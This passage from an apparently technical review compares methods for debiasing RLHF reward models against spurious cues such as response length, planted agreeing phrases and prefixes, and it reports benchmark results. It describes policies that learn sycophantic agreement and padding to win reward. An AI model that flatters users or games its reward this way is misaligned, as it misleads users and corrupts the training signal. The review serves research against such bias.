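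The unconditional penalty compares the rewards of all responses across bins, while the conditional penalty compares preferred responses only with preferred ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones. Suppose people prefer 70% of the long responses and 30% of the short ones because the long ones are better, and the reward model gives each preferred response 1 point and each rejected one 0. Long responses then average 0.7 points and short ones 0.3, so the unconditional penalty is positive even though the annotators never judged length. The conditional penalty is zero. Like a split by outcome, however, the conditional penalty assumes that quality is unrelated to length once the label is known.

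To test sycophancy, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20%. They then trained policies on the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. The policies' sycophancy score was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because the paper defines the score in two ways, first as the percentage of prompts for which all 50 answers contain the phrase, and then as the percentage for which any answer does. If the policy used the phrase equally often on every prompt, a score of 19.8% would mean that about 97% of answers contained it under the first definition and 0.4% under the second. In the prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement is appropriate. The test therefore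 shows that the penalty can weaken a reward for a fixed phrase, but not that it stops a model from agreeing with false claims.

For length, stronger penalties led the reward model to rank shorter responses higher. Policies trained with either version tended to win more often than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

Neither the conditional nor the unconditional penalty was better in every test. In tests with film reviews, where positive reviews in training always mentioned a particular subject, the conditional penalty reduced the bias more. But when that subject was acting, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy on reviews that didn't mention acting from 75.5% to 54.8%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 89.5%.

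Ye and colleagues penalize several attributes at once. They describe their method as learning "group-invariant kernels," where "group" means a mathematical group of transformations, such as lengthening a response or changing its tone, not a group of data. They pooled their training data from eight preference datasets, though they could have split it by source.

Their method counts characters, measures how varied the vocabulary is, and has GPT-4o score each response for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Including helpfulness is risky, since most developers want to reward it. The loss for a pair is roughly

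$$-\log\sigma(m-\lambda_1 k) + \lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,a_j)^2$$

where $k$, between 0 and 1, is the similarity of the two responses in the measured attributes, and the last term contains the correlation between the reward and each attribute $a_j$ in a training batch. The first change demands a larger margin when the responses are similar in those attributes, which gives such pairs more influence on training. The effect is small. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, so a pair with a margin of zero gains at most 5% in weight.

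The resulting reward had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, a benchmark with several styles of each response. Yet its accuracy was 90.6% on the Easy part, where the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and 46.9% on the Hard part, where the opposite is true. A Skywork reward model scored almost the same, with 89.0% and 46.6%. A reward that ignored style would do about equally well on both parts.

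One possible explanation is that the penalty uses scores, while the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on margins. Suppose one prompt has answers of 400 and 500 words, another has answers of 20 and 120 words, and the longer answer scores 1 point more in each case. If the shorter answers both score 0, reward is positively correlated with length. Subtracting 0.26 points from both answers to the first prompt makes the correlation zero but leaves both margins unchanged, so the model still prefers the longer answer to each prompt. Wang and colleagues' penalty also uses scores, so it could have the same loophole, which IRMv1 avoids by using margins.

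### Separating attributes without measuring them

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which doesn't require a list of spurious attributes. It splits the model's internal representation of a response into a causal part and a non-causal part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. An adversary is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and training removes the information in that part that helps the prediction. Another training term limits how much information the causal part can hold.

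The researchers added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to responses in HH-RLHF, mostly preferred ones. They call this a sycophantic phrase, although it neither praises nor agrees with the user. In the test set, preferred and rejected responses each had a 30% probability of receiving the prefix.

| Reward model | Accuracy without planted prefixes | Accuracy with planted prefixes | Change in points |
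|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

If the test prefixes were independent, 42% of pairs had the prefix on only one response. A model that always followed the prefix in those pairs, and did as well as usual on the rest, would score 61.9%. The standard model scored slightly lower, so it probably followed the prefix almost every time.

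It's less clear why the prefix had little effect on CausalRM. The prefix predicts the label very well, so the training objective favors storing it in the causal part, and the adversary pushes it out of the other part. Limiting information may explain the result, since InfoRM also relies on such a limit and lost only 4 points. But nothing in the pooled pairs identifies the prefix as spurious, so the result may not carry over to attributes such as length.

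Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a model can recover all the hidden features independent of a spurious attribute if the developer can measure that attribute and it varies enough. This guarantee protects too little when quality and length are correlated, because completeness is then treated as spurious.

Without a measured attribute, the theory of Ng and colleagues requires several annotators. Each must care about every wanted feature, and no spurious feature may influence them all. Length probably violates the second condition, since most PRISM participants reward it to some degree. Invariant risk minimization requires only that the weights differ between groups. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a measured attribute.

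### Ties and reweighted pairs

Developers can also change the training data without dividing it. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious attribute, such as an answer and a padded copy. They pick the winner at random, so the average loss on a tie is lowest when the margin is zero. A set of ties that differ in length resembles an environment in which the longer response wins 50% of the time and quality never differs. Moya and colleagues train the policy directly on the pairs and show that the most useful ties tend to be those with the largest margins under the current model.

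*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) keeps the original pairs but changes how much each one counts. It estimates how extra weight on a pair would affect the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench, then chooses weights expected to lower accuracy on Easy and raise it on Hard. After retraining, a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The weights were chosen using RM-Bench, so the gain on Hard is not a held-out result. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The same weights also reduced the bias of smaller and larger Gemma models.

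### What a developer must know in advance

| Approach | What the developer must have | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Split by source, batch or domain | The recorded origin or subject of each pair | The unwanted attribute's link to the label varies, and quality's link does not |
| Constructed split | A measurement of the attribute | Sampling by outcome does not distort the link between quality and the label |
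| Environment inference with EIIL | Preference pairs and a reference model | The reference model relies mainly on the unwanted attribute |
| DIAL | Unlabeled responses from the target domain | The same preferences apply in both domains |
| Penalty on a measured attribute | A measurement of the attribute | Quality is unrelated to the attribute, either overall or once the label is known |
| CausalRM | Preference pairs | The model's causal part excludes the unwanted attribute, which the pairs alone cannot guarantee |
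| Ties | A way to edit the attribute | The edit leaves quality unchanged |
| Reweighted pairs | A benchmark in which the attribute favors the right answer in some pairs and the wrong one in others | Gains on the benchmark carry over to other data |

Measured attributes and recorded splits fail in different situations. If the longer response wins 70% of the time in every source dataset, batch and domain, none of those splits can remove the reward model's reliance on length, but a penalty on word count can. If annotators in one dataset like rhetorical questions and nobody has thought to measure them, only the recorded split might remove the effect of that preference. A developer could combine the two by penalizing length directly and using the source datasets as environments for everything else.

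### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have trained the same reward model under more than one of the five kinds of split. The closest comparisons use other kinds of data. For example, Lin and colleagues used house prices to compare ten-year segments with learned and inferred environments.

A direct comparison could pool MultiPref, the Arena data and the PRISM dataset, because their agreement rates have already been measured. The source split would have three environments. The batch split could divide the PRISM data further, separating participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations from everyone else. For the domain split, a language model could tag every prompt by subject. Word counts would define the constructed split, and EIIL would produce the inferred one. All five splits would divide the same pairs, so any difference in the results would come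 from how the pairs were assigned to environments.

Each split also needs a shuffled copy, with the data assigned at random to environments of the same sizes, because a penalty that ignored environments produced much of the improvement in the robot experiments. If the real split does no better than its shuffled copy, the environments contributed nothing. Pooled training should get as much tuning as the penalized versions. With three values of $\lambda$ (10, 100 and 1,000) and five repetitions, the five splits and their copies require 150 training runs, plus the pooled ones.

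Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs would be a poor way to choose between the reward models, because length helps predict those labels. A better test would use three edited copies of each of 1,000 held-out answers: one with padding, one with a compliment at the start and one with a factual error. The ideal reward model would not prefer the padded or complimentary copies to the originals, and would score the copies with errors lower. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of each preference rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. The researchers could then train a policy on each reward model and compare the length, flattery and accuracy of the policies' answers at the same distance from the starting model.

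These tests should also record each attribute's agreement rate in every environment before training. If the splits where length's agreement rate differs most between environments don't produce the largest drop in the preference for padding, agreement rates are a poor guide to choosing a split.
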